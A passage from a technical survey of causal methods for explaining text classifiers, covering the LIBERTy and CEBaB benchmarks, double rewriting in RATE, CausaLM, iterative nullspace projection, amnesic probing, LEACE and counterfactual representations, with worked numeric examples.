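| Workplace violence | Job interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
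| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Applicant's personal statement | One of three grades | 998 |

The graph for workplace violence follows a study of nurses in Minnesota. The other two draw on medical knowledge and labour statistics. Each concept has an equation with a noise term. In the CV dataset, for example, an applicant's education is

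E = round(0.4 × (R + A + G) + ε)

limited to values from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). R, A and G are number codes for race, age group and gender, with 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Take a woman with R = 1, A = 1 and ε = 0.5. The sum is 1.3, so she has a bachelor's degree. If an intervention sets her gender to male and keeps the noise, the sum becomes 1.7 and the applicant has a master's degree. Work experience depends on education through another equation, so it may increase as well, as a total effect requires.

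GPT-4o then writes the applicant's statement from the concept values, a persona and a template. The persona supplies personal details, such as a reason for choosing the career, and the template is an outline of a real statement. Both are exogenous variables. Toker and colleagues record them and reuse them for the counterfactual text, so they don't have to infer the noise, which Pearl's abduction step normally requires.

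They also set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token at every step. With sampling, the two texts could differ because of unrecorded random choices. But without the personas and templates, deterministic decoding would always produce the same text for the same concept values.

The counterfactuals are exact in the sense that they follow from the causal model's equations, one of which is GPT-4o itself, but they are not minimal edits. In one example from the CV dataset, only the applicant's socioeconomic background changes, from low to medium, but the new statement adds a mention of opportunities to lead teams. A classifier that rewards leadership would respond to this addition, and the benchmark would count the response as an effect of the applicant's background.

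Human annotators recognised 94.2% of the intended concept values, although only 84.7% in the CV dataset, and rated the plausibility of the counterfactuals at 4.44 out of 5.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Toker and colleagues explain five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the datasets, and only prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. One of their two scores for explanation methods, the error distance, is the mean of the L2 distance, the cosine distance and the norm difference between the actual and the estimated ICaCE. They average this score over the texts for each concept change and then over the changes.

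Their version of order-faithfulness compares two changes to the same text. Suppose a change in an applicant's education affects the probabilities of the three grades by −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and a change in gender affects them by −0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives −0.2, 0.05 and 0.15. If the same subtraction on a method's estimates gives −0.1, 0.15 and −0.05, the signs agree for two of the three grades, and the score is 0.67. The final score averages this over all texts and pairs of changes. Random guessing would give about 0.5 if there were no ties.

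The benchmark covers eight methods from four families: generation, matching, erasure and concept attribution. The generation method uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the original text. The five matching methods differ in how they measure similarity, and each averages over the three best candidates. Concept attribution combines TCAV and Shapley values and only gives scores for whole datasets, so it is not in the following table.

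| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the classifier's label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generation by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
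| Linear erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The figures for erasure cover only the disease dataset and the three trained models, because erasing a concept only makes sense if the concept can be absent, as a symptom can. On those texts and models, generation is only slightly better than erasure, with an average error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47. The best of the matching methods has an average error of 0.29 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79.

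Matching also ranked the concepts best over whole datasets. With the label-trained encoder, it put 78% to 88% of concept pairs in the right order, depending on the dataset, compared with 48% to 77% for generation and 33% to 45% for concept attribution. These results contradict the practical promise of the theorem by Gat and colleagues, because generated texts that approximate counterfactuals in the everyday sense can still lead to poor rankings of the effects.

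### Why the ranking reversed

Generation easily beat matching on CEBaB, but all five matching methods beat generation on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to how the reference texts were produced. CEBaB's human editors made small changes to an existing review, and a language model does much the same when asked to change one concept, so its edits resemble the reference. In LIBERTy, the reference is the text that the causal process would have produced, and an edit that looks human need not resemble it. Matching methods have an advantage on LIBERTy because their candidates come from that process.

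An experiment by Gat and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They built a second benchmark from tweets, in which the concepts were the writer's age, gender and job. GPT-4 wrote the reference texts by editing other tweets, and ChatGPT wrote the counterfactuals that the generation method used. Generation again had the lower average error, at 0.39 compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. No human wrote these references, so generation seems to benefit from the reference being an edit, whoever makes it. However, the experiment put matching at a disadvantage, because all the candidates were about different subjects from the original tweet.

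On LIBERTy, generation had its highest error, 0.67, on the disease dataset, where five of the seven symptoms have no effect on any other symptom. The error was 0.52 on the CV dataset, where gender affects education and education affects almost everything else. If generation failed because language models don't know how a change in one concept affects the others, the error should have been higher on the CV dataset. Telling Gemini which concepts were mediators did not help much. In a comparison of four prompts on the CV dataset, the errors ranged from 0.54 to 0.59, and the prompt that named both mediators and confounders came third with 0.57.

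The relevant part of the causal process is therefore probably the last step, in which GPT-4o turns concept values into prose. In one example from the disease dataset, the counterfactual was meant to remove the original post's mention of slight weakness. An editor would have deleted a sentence about feeling tired, but GPT-4o rewrote most of the post. The new version says of a niece and nephew that the symptoms make it "difficult to keep up with their youthful energy", so the supposedly exact counterfactual still hints at weakness. No editor could have predicted this sentence, and it isn't clear that a good explanation should predict it.

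Another possible explanation is that different language models wrote the texts. GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the references and the candidates for matching, while Gemini wrote the generated counterfactuals. If Gemini's style affects a classifier, generation is at a disadvantage unrelated to causal structure. Having GPT-4o edit its own texts would help separate the two explanations. Style can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT's edits did well on CEBaB, where people had written all the other texts.

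The choice of explained models also somewhat favored the winning method. Its encoder is a DeBERTa trained to predict the same label as the explained classifiers, one of which is also a DeBERTa. The method's error is 0.16 for that classifier, but 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o screens CVs, generation has the lowest error of any method, at 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the label-trained encoder, although the encoder still ranks the concepts slightly better.

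Toker and colleagues suggest that this encoder does well because training on the label teaches it which similarities matter. But on CEBaB, matching with an encoder trained on star ratings was hardly better than choosing at random. A plausible reason is that such an encoder places reviews with the same rating close together. If the food becomes bad, the closest match may be a review with bad food and excellent service, which has much the same rating as the original. The estimated effect of the food is then too small. It is unclear why this did not happen on LIBERTy.

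A more general objection is that LIBERTy's world is artificial. Its equations are crude, and a single language model wrote all the texts. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation has to be faithful to the classifier, whatever world the texts come from. This is right for the reference effects, since a classifier's response to a synthetic text is a real response. But the best method on synthetic texts may not be the best on human ones. LIBERTy's texts suit matching unusually well, because GPT-4o was instructed to mention every concept, so a small classifier can recover the concept values with 90% to 96% accuracy, and because the candidates share the originals' templates and personas. Restaurant reviews by real diners are more varied, and many don't mention the noise or the service.

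The two benchmarks therefore support a narrower conclusion than either ranking suggests. Edits work well for predicting how a classifier responds to edits, and matching works well for predicting its response to new texts from the same source if that source is uniform and the collection is large enough.

### How strongly the models respond

LIBERTy also lets researchers compare classifiers with the process that generated their training data. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities after each intervention, then average these sums to measure the model's sensitivity to the concept. For two of the datasets, they use the equations to calculate the corresponding effect on the true label. The table shows some of the results.

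| Concept | True effect | DeBERTa | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: gender | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Violence: race | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Violence: seniority | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| CV: gender | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CV: education | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| CV: experience | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

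The models did not reliably learn the causal structure from training on the labels. DeBERTa's predictions change with education about as much as they should, but change little with experience, which is correlated with education in the training data.

Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama and GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic concepts, and attribute this to later training stages, when developers try to reduce bias. The evidence is mixed. Llama responds weakly to every concept in the violence dataset, including a nurse's seniority and department. GPT-4o responds to a nurse's race more strongly than to seniority, and more strongly than the true effect justifies. Neither model was trained on these datasets, so there is no reason to expect their responses to match the equations.

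### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites a text to change one concept often changes other things too, for example by correcting spelling, tidying the formatting or polishing the tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a simple correction in *RATE*. They study reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training, but the method works for any program that turns a text into a number.

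Suppose W is the attribute of interest, with the value 1 if a text has it and 0 if it doesn't. The obvious approach compares the original with a rewrite in which W is different. Reber and colleagues rewrite the rewrite, so that W returns to its original value, and compare the two rewritten texts. For an original y that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the reward and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y with W = w. Both texts have now been through the language model, so changes that it makes to every text cancel out.

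They demonstrate this with an attribute that should not affect the reward: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o changed the beginning and also corrected the spelling, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, comparing originals with single rewrites became more biased as the number of mistakes grew, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

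Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions:

- The accidental changes have the same distribution whichever way the language model changes the attribute.
- The accidental changes and the attribute contribute separately to the reward, so the effect of one does not depend on the other.

Both assumptions can fail. The first fails if the side effects of a rewrite depend on its direction. For example, a language model may add new claims when it lengthens a text and remove some when it shortens one. The second fails if a reward model penalises spelling mistakes more in a helpful answer than in an unhelpful one. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions for the method to work, and do not claim that they always hold.

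They also tested the method on a sentiment classifier, whose scores should hardly depend on the length of a review. They selected reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. As the correlation grew, so did the difference in average scores between long and short reviews. The single-rewrite estimate of length's effect stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

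When Reber and colleagues compared average rewards, several leading reward models seemed to prefer long answers, but the effect was much smaller with the double-rewriting correction. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may largely be an artefact of comparing averages. The developers of one model had tried to remove this bias from an earlier model. The new model improved less than it had seemed to, and may have started to penalise complex answers instead.

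Double rewriting could also help explain why generation performs poorly on LIBERTy. If Gemini's style causes the error, comparing two texts by Gemini should reduce it. If the error instead arises because GPT-4o rewrites whole passages when a concept changes, a second rewrite by Gemini will make little difference.

### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Large language models can also explain their own answers in words, and concept effects can be used to check these explanations. For each concept in a question, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) compares the concept's causal effect on the model's answer with the effect implied by the model's explanations, which depends on how often the model cites the concept as an influence. The explanations come from the original question and from counterfactual versions in which the concept has a different value. The model is faithful on that question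 to the extent that the two sets of effects agree, so a faithful model often mentions concepts with large effects and rarely mentions those with negligible ones.

Suppose a language model grades CVs and explains its grades. Its explanations mention education in 90% of cases and never mention gender. They are faithful in this sense if changing the education on a CV has a large effect on the grade and changing the gender has none. If changing the gender also has a large effect, even explanations that sound sensible leave out a real influence on the grade.

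The accuracy of this check depends on the quality of the counterfactual questions. If a rewrite that changes an applicant's gender also makes the CV sound less confident, the measured effect of gender includes the effect of tone. An explanation that leaves out gender could then look unfaithful even though the model responded only to the tone.

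## Removing a concept from the representation

A classification layer receives only the encoder's representation of a text. Researchers can therefore try to remove a concept from the representation, instead of rewriting the text, and measure how the output changes. *CausaLM* trains a new encoder to do this. Other methods keep the existing encoder and remove the concept from its vectors with a linear formula.

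### Training an encoder to forget

Feder and colleagues chose to change the encoder because changing the text was too hard at the time. Human editing was slow and expensive, and the text generators of 2021 rarely produced realistic rewrites. Some concepts, such as the topic of a review, cannot change at all without a completely new text. They therefore look for an encoder φ^C that gives the same vector to any two texts X and X′ that differ only in the concept C:

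φ^C(X) = φ^C(X′)

An encoder that turned every text into the same vector would also meet this condition, so φ^C must represent all other concepts much as the original encoder does.

Feder and colleagues intervene after BERT's general training and before its training on labelled texts. BERT continues with its usual tasks, which are to predict hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. They attach two small classifiers to the encoder, one for the treated concept, which the encoder should forget, and one for a control concept, which it should keep. The encoder learns to minimise

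L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λ × L_treated

where each L is the average error on one task and λ, which they set to 1, is the weight given to forgetting. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the classifier for the treated concept fails.

The concept classifier must keep training to detect the concept, because its failure would otherwise not show that the concept had been removed. Gradient reversal trains the classifier and the encoder in the same pass. During training, the gradient travels back from each classifier to the encoder and determines how the encoder's parameters change. A layer between the encoder and the concept classifier passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. As a result, the classifier gets better at detecting the concept while the encoder changes to make detection harder.

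To remove adjectives, for example, the procedure hides every adjective in a text and an equal number of other words, and the treated-concept classifier predicts which hidden words were adjectives. The control task is to label the parts of speech of the other words. When the treated concept is gender, the control concept is race, and vice versa.

Feder and colleagues then train one classifier on the original encoder and another on the altered one. They call the average difference between the two the textual representation-based average treatment effect (TReATE):

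TReATE = (1/n) × ∑ᵢ ∑ₗ |zₗ(xᵢ) − zₗ^C(xᵢ)|

Here zₗ(xᵢ) is the probability that the original classifier assigns to class l for text i, and zₗ^C(xᵢ) is the probability from the classifier with the altered encoder. If the probabilities for one text are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the original encoder and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 with the altered one, that text contributes 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

### Estimates and true effects

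To check these estimates, Feder and colleagues needed texts with known counterfactuals. They expanded an existing set of sentences for detecting bias into the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC), which has 33,738 sentences built from 42 templates. The classifier predicts the mood of a sentence, such as joy or anger. In the sentence "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", changing the gender replaces "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he", while changing the race replaces "Sara" with "Nia". To create counterfactuals for adjectives, they deleted all the adjectives from product and film reviews.

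Each dataset has three versions, which differ in how strongly the concept correlates with the label. For gender they are:

- balanced: names are random with respect to mood
- gentle: 90% of joyful sentences and half of the others have female names
- aggressive: 90% of joyful sentences and 10% of the others have female names

The versions for race follow the same pattern. For adjectives, the gentle version leaves out the half of the negative reviews with the highest share of adjectives. The aggressive version also leaves out the half of the positive reviews with the lowest share.

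The table compares the true effects with TReATE and two alternatives. "Difference of averages" is the correlational baseline Goyal and colleagues used for images. In the last column, iterative nullspace projection, a linear method explained below, replaces the altered encoder.

| Concept and version | True effect | TReATE | Difference of averages | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
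| Adjectives, gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives, aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

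(The baseline of 0.080 for balanced race may be a misprint for 0.008, since the published confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.014.)

TReATE is never off by more than 0.04, and it clearly separates the classifier that depends heavily on race from the two that hardly do. It is less reliable for small effects. The estimate for balanced gender is 45% too high, and the one for balanced race is more than three times the true effect. TReATE also ranks balanced race above gentle race, the reverse of the true order.

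Feder and colleagues ran further checks that need no counterfactual texts. A new classifier trained on the altered representations could identify gender or adjectives only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. They also trained mood classifiers on the aggressive data and tested them on the balanced data. The altered encoder raised accuracy from 92.4% to 97.1% when the concept was gender and from 92.2% to 97.0% when it was race, evidently because the classifiers depended less on the misleading correlation.

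Nobody could write counterfactual reviews for topics, so they checked whether the results were plausible. In the aggressive version, removing a topic typical of films had an estimated effect of 0.605 on film reviews, 0.492 on DVD reviews and 0.267 on reviews of kitchen appliances.

### What the numbers compare

A concept's effect on a classifier is a change in that classifier's output, but TReATE compares two separately trained classifiers. The one with the altered encoder can learn to compensate for the missing concept. Suppose every review that contains "terrible" also mentions a refund, and the original classifier relies only on "terrible". A classifier that cannot use adjectives may rely on "refund" instead and give every review the same score as before. TReATE would then be zero, even though deleting "terrible" would change the original classifier's output.

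Separate training can also make the estimate too high. Even two networks trained on the same data rarely give exactly the same probabilities, and the absolute differences between them cannot cancel out. TReATE is therefore likely to be above zero for a concept with no effect, which may explain the 0.046 for balanced race. One could measure this excess by giving an encoder the same extra training without the forgetting. Feder and colleagues define such a comparison but leave it out of their tables of effects.

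For gender and race, the true effect and the estimate also measure different changes. The true effect measures exchanging one value for another, whereas TReATE measures removing the concept, a limitation that Feder and colleagues acknowledge. If a sentence scores 0.6 for joy with a female name and 0.4 with a male name, a classifier that has no information about gender might give it 0.5. Exchanging the names changes the score by 0.2, but removing gender changes it by only 0.1. TReATE should therefore be about half the true effect. The close match for aggressive race, 0.332 against 0.345, is probably partly due to other differences between the two classifiers.

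The comparison with the correlational baseline has a different problem. Feder and colleagues calculate the true effect by taking absolute changes for each text and then averaging them. For the baseline, they average first and take the absolute difference afterwards. Opposite changes therefore cancel out in the baseline but not in the true effect. Two texts are enough to show this:

| | Joy score with male name | Joy score with female name | Change |
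|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Text 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

If joy is one of two classes, the other class's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The absolute changes add up to 0.4 for each text, so the "true effect" is 0.4. The average score is 0.5 with either kind of name, so the difference of averages is zero. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is also zero because it averages before taking the difference.

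There is no confounding in this example, and there should be almost none in the balanced gender data, where names are chosen at random. The difference of averages in that data is in effect the result of a randomised experiment. It is 0.020, while the "true effect" is 0.086, and most of this gap must come from the order of averaging. The table therefore makes correlational methods look worse than they are. In the aggressive versions, confounding and cancellation both affect the baseline, and the published figures do not separate them.

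The figures for nullspace projection are averaged in the same order as TReATE, but they come from a logistic regression that reads a single summary vector. The study's other classifiers also read the vectors of all the individual tokens. Feder and colleagues suggest that nullspace projection overestimates effects because it does not protect control concepts, but some of the 0.591 for balanced race may come from the difference in classifiers.

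### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove a concept without retraining the encoder. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the representation x. A linear probe reads x only along the direction of its weight vector w, so they delete that part of x:

x_new = x − (w·x / |w|²) × w

The new vectors lie in the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which w·x is zero, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. A new probe may still detect the concept along another direction. The method therefore repeats both steps until no linear probe predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common value.

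In one test, gender was removed from a collection of word vectors in 35 rounds. A linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can combine directions in nonlinear ways, still reached 85.0%. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. That may be enough when a linear classification layer comes directly after the erasure, but if more network layers follow, they may recover the concept.

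### Amnesic probing

A successful probe shows that a representation contains a concept, but the rest of the network may not use it. To test whether it does, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erases the concept and measures how much the network's performance drops. It uses nullspace projection instead of adversarial training, which would replace the original network and so require comparing two separately trained classifiers.

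They add two controls:

- They remove the same number of random directions. If that does as much damage, the drop is no evidence that the network uses the concept.
- They give the correct value of the concept back to the network and retrain its last layer. If performance does not recover, the erasure removed other information too.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Before erasure, BERT predicted the words in their test sentences with 94% accuracy.

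| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions | After giving the property back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% | 74% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 90% | 12% | 56% | 93% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Types of named entity | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% | 96% |
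| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

A probe can find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information does not lower BERT's accuracy, so this part of BERT does not seem to use it. Across the properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasure lowered BERT's accuracy. The evidence that BERT uses broad parts of speech is much stronger, because erasing them lowers its accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with only 4 for random removal.

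Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical dependencies are important, but their own controls make this doubtful. Erasing the dependency information removed 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random did almost as much damage. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to predict hidden words, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy from 57% to 4.7%.

### Correlated concepts

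Removing random directions shows how much damage erasure does in general, but not whether the directions erased for one concept also carried a second, correlated concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that they routinely do.

Suppose a classifier identifies surgeons from short biographies. It represents each biography as two numbers, g and p, where g is 1 for men and −1 for women, and p is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. Half the people are men, 80% of the men are surgeons and 80% of the women are nurses. The classifier outputs p as its score and does not use g.

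In the best case, the first probe for gender uses only g, and the projection sets g to zero. But p still predicts gender better than chance, with 80% accuracy, so the next round removes p as well. Every biography is then represented as (0, 0), and the classifier can do no better than chance. Someone using amnesic probing would see a large drop in accuracy and conclude that the classifier had used gender.

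Kumar and colleagues prove that even the first probe can go wrong. When g alone predicts gender perfectly, a probe trained to find the widest gap between the groups still gives weight to p if p helps separate the cases nearest the boundary. The projection then mixes g and p, so a classifier that depended only on profession may come to depend on gender.

They tested this on classifiers they had trained on texts with a single value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Unless negation and contradiction were uncorrelated, nullspace projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In synthetic data where the concept and the label agreed in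 80% of texts, they stopped the projection when accuracy began to fall. By then, changing the concept in a text changed the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure.

Adversarial training did no better in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. It reduced the classifier's dependence on negation words, but a substantial part remained, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. They trained the classifier and the adversary together, whereas Feder and colleagues complete the forgetting before they train the classifier, so the results may not transfer directly to *CausaLM*.

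The underlying conflict does transfer. If the encoder keeps p as a control concept, gender remains 80% predictable, and if it makes gender unpredictable, it has to distort p. EEEC hardly tests this, because gender and race seem to vary independently in it. In a clinical note described by Feder and colleagues, a patient's depression leads to the doctor's recommendation, so no encoder can keep all the information about the recommendation while removing all the information about the depression.

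### Zero covariance

One reply to this criticism is that nullspace projection removes far more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares it with a single projection along the difference between the groups' average vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and changed the similarities between other words less.

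Belrose and colleagues worked out the smallest change that is enough. Their method, from *LEACE* (2023), is short for "least-squares concept erasure". It rests on a proof that these three statements about a representation X and a concept Z are equivalent:

- No linear classifier can predict Z from X with a lower average loss than a classifier that ignores X, for any convex loss function (which includes the usual ones).
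- The average vector is the same for every value of Z.
- Every component of X has zero covariance with Z.

The link between averages and covariance is a short calculation. If Zⱼ is 1 for texts with value j and 0 for the others, then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

This is zero exactly when group j has the same average as the whole population. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least as high as its loss on the group's average vector. If all the groups have the same average vector, the classifier can do no better than a constant prediction.

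Many linear formulas produce zero covariance. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance. For a concept with two values it is

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where μ is the average vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the components and d lists the covariance of each component with the concept. The fraction measures how strongly x resembles one group rather than the other. LEACE subtracts that multiple of d.

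For the biographies, d is (1, 0.6) because g and p have a covariance of 0.6. The fraction works out as g, so LEACE turns (g, p) into (0, p − 0.6g):

| Person | Share | Original | After nullspace projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1.6) |
| Female surgeon | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.6) |
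| Female nurse | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.4) |

The second number now averages zero for both men and women, and its sign still identifies the profession. LEACE has preserved much more than nullspace projection did.

LEACE has a similar advantage on real representations. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and nullspace projection removed 360. The choice of method also changed the amnesic probe's conclusion. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did the most at layer 11.

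LEACE also changes representations little enough to be used at every layer of a large language model in turn. With no intervention, LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits to encode each byte of text. Removing random directions made no difference, but erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised the figure to 1.73. An older linear method raised it to 3.24, and Belrose and colleagues point out that anyone relying on that method alone would have overestimated the effect.

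But the table also shows that LEACE does not solve the problem of correlated concepts. The classifier's score was p alone, so it did not use gender. After erasure, a male surgeon scores 0.4 and a female surgeon 1.6. Every score has changed by 0.6, so someone using amnesic probing would still conclude that the classifier uses gender.

Any erasure method that leaves zero covariance between the representation and gender must change every linear score that was correlated with gender, whatever the reason for the correlation. It removes the entire gap between the groups' average scores, which is the same gap that a correlational comparison would have found. Although erasure intervenes on the vector, the size of the change in the score depends on an association in the data.

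The controls in amnesic probing do not reliably detect this error. After nullspace projection, a retrained layer that is given gender back can identify only 80% of the professions, so the control correctly shows that something else is missing. After LEACE, a retrained layer that is given gender back can add 0.6g to p − 0.6g and recover p exactly. Performance returns to normal, so the control wrongly indicates that only gender was missing.

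A nonlinear classifier can also still detect the erased concept. In the table, every positive number below 1 belongs to a man and every larger one to a woman, so such a classifier could recover gender perfectly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes using the gradients of a nonlinear probe to find what to remove. But Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no feasible method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless it is known in detail how the data was generated.

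### Erasure within groups

If profession explains why the score is correlated with gender, one remedy is to erase gender separately within each profession. Surgeons all have p = 1 and nurses all share another value of p, so men and women in the same profession differ only in g. Erasing that difference turns (g, p) into (0, p). The score doesn't change, which is correct because the classifier ignores gender.

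Ravfogel and colleagues already used a version of this idea in 2020, training each new probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. They wanted fairer classifiers and had noticed that gender could be hidden across a whole dataset but still be detectable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts LEACE, which equalises the groups' averages across the whole dataset, with a condition that applies within each class of the task. It also notes that a score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. In the example, after LEACE, a randomly chosen man has a higher number than a randomly chosen woman 64% of the time.

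Leakage of this kind may explain one LEACE result. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of real biographies. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in the share of correctly classified biographies fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the altered representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The refitted classifier may have used differences between men and women within the same profession.

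Another recent method, SPLINCE, erases the concept across the whole dataset but keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the conditions behind LEACE and SPLINCE from a single framework. Protecting the task label does not answer Kumar and colleagues, because SPLINCE still produces zero covariance with the concept and so must also change the score of the classifier that ignores gender. In the biography example, SPLINCE's two conditions turn p into (p − 0.6g)/0.64. A male surgeon then scores about 0.63 and a female surgeon 2.5, a wider gap than after LEACE.

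The problem also affects steering, in which researchers change a language model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its representations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a direction is a special case of LEACE when the representations' components are standardised and uncorrelated. A change in behaviour after such an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model used the concept itself, unless the researcher has ruled out correlated concepts.

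Erasing within groups is a more promising way to estimate causal effects, because it adjusts for the confounder much as the back-door formula does. But it needs labels for every confounder. If gender is also correlated with age, for example, the groups have to match on both profession and age, and each additional concept leaves fewer texts in each group. If a correlated concept, such as an author's political leaning, has no labels, erasure will remove part of it along with the concept under study.

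## Replacing a concept's value in the representation

Erasure shows how a classifier's output changes when information about a concept is removed. Many questions instead compare two values of the concept, such as how the score of a man's biography would change if it were about a woman. A counterfactual representation is a vector that stands in for the encoder's output on a text rewritten in this way, so the text itself doesn't have to be rewritten. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) compute this vector with a few linear regressions. Their method also works where a rewritten text would make no sense. It handles concepts with more than two values, so it can show which of several groups a classifier treats differently.

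*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) had already applied a similar method to grammar. It changes only the part of a word's vector that marks whether the word is inside a relative clause. If a language model's word predictions then change as English grammar requires, the model uses that information.

### Keeping one part and predicting the other

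Lemberger and Saillenfest's method has three steps.

1. Split each representation x into two parts at right angles to each other. The part x∥ lies in the directions that covary with the concept, and x⊥ is the rest. Since x⊥ has zero covariance with the concept, no linear classifier can predict the concept from it.
2. Keep x⊥ unchanged.
3. Take only the texts that have the target value z, and fit a linear regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥. Use its prediction as the new x∥:

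x∥_new = W(z) × x⊥ + b(z)

The number of directions in x∥ is one less than the number of concept values. For a concept with two values and BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, x∥ is therefore a single number and x⊥ contains everything else.

For example, suppose x⊥ is also a single number, and a man's biography has x⊥ = 2 and x∥ = 0.3. For women's biographies, the regression predicts x∥ = 0.5x⊥ + 1. The new x∥ is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the counterfactual representation is (2, 2). The calculation does not use the original 0.3, so every man's biography with x⊥ = 2 gets the same counterfactual.

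### Is this a counterfactual in Pearl's sense?

Lemberger and Saillenfest argue that their formula is theoretically sound because it agrees with Pearl's definition of a counterfactual. To show this, they construct a structural causal model with the following arrows:

- concept → x∥
- x⊥ → x∥
- x∥ → prediction
- x⊥ → prediction

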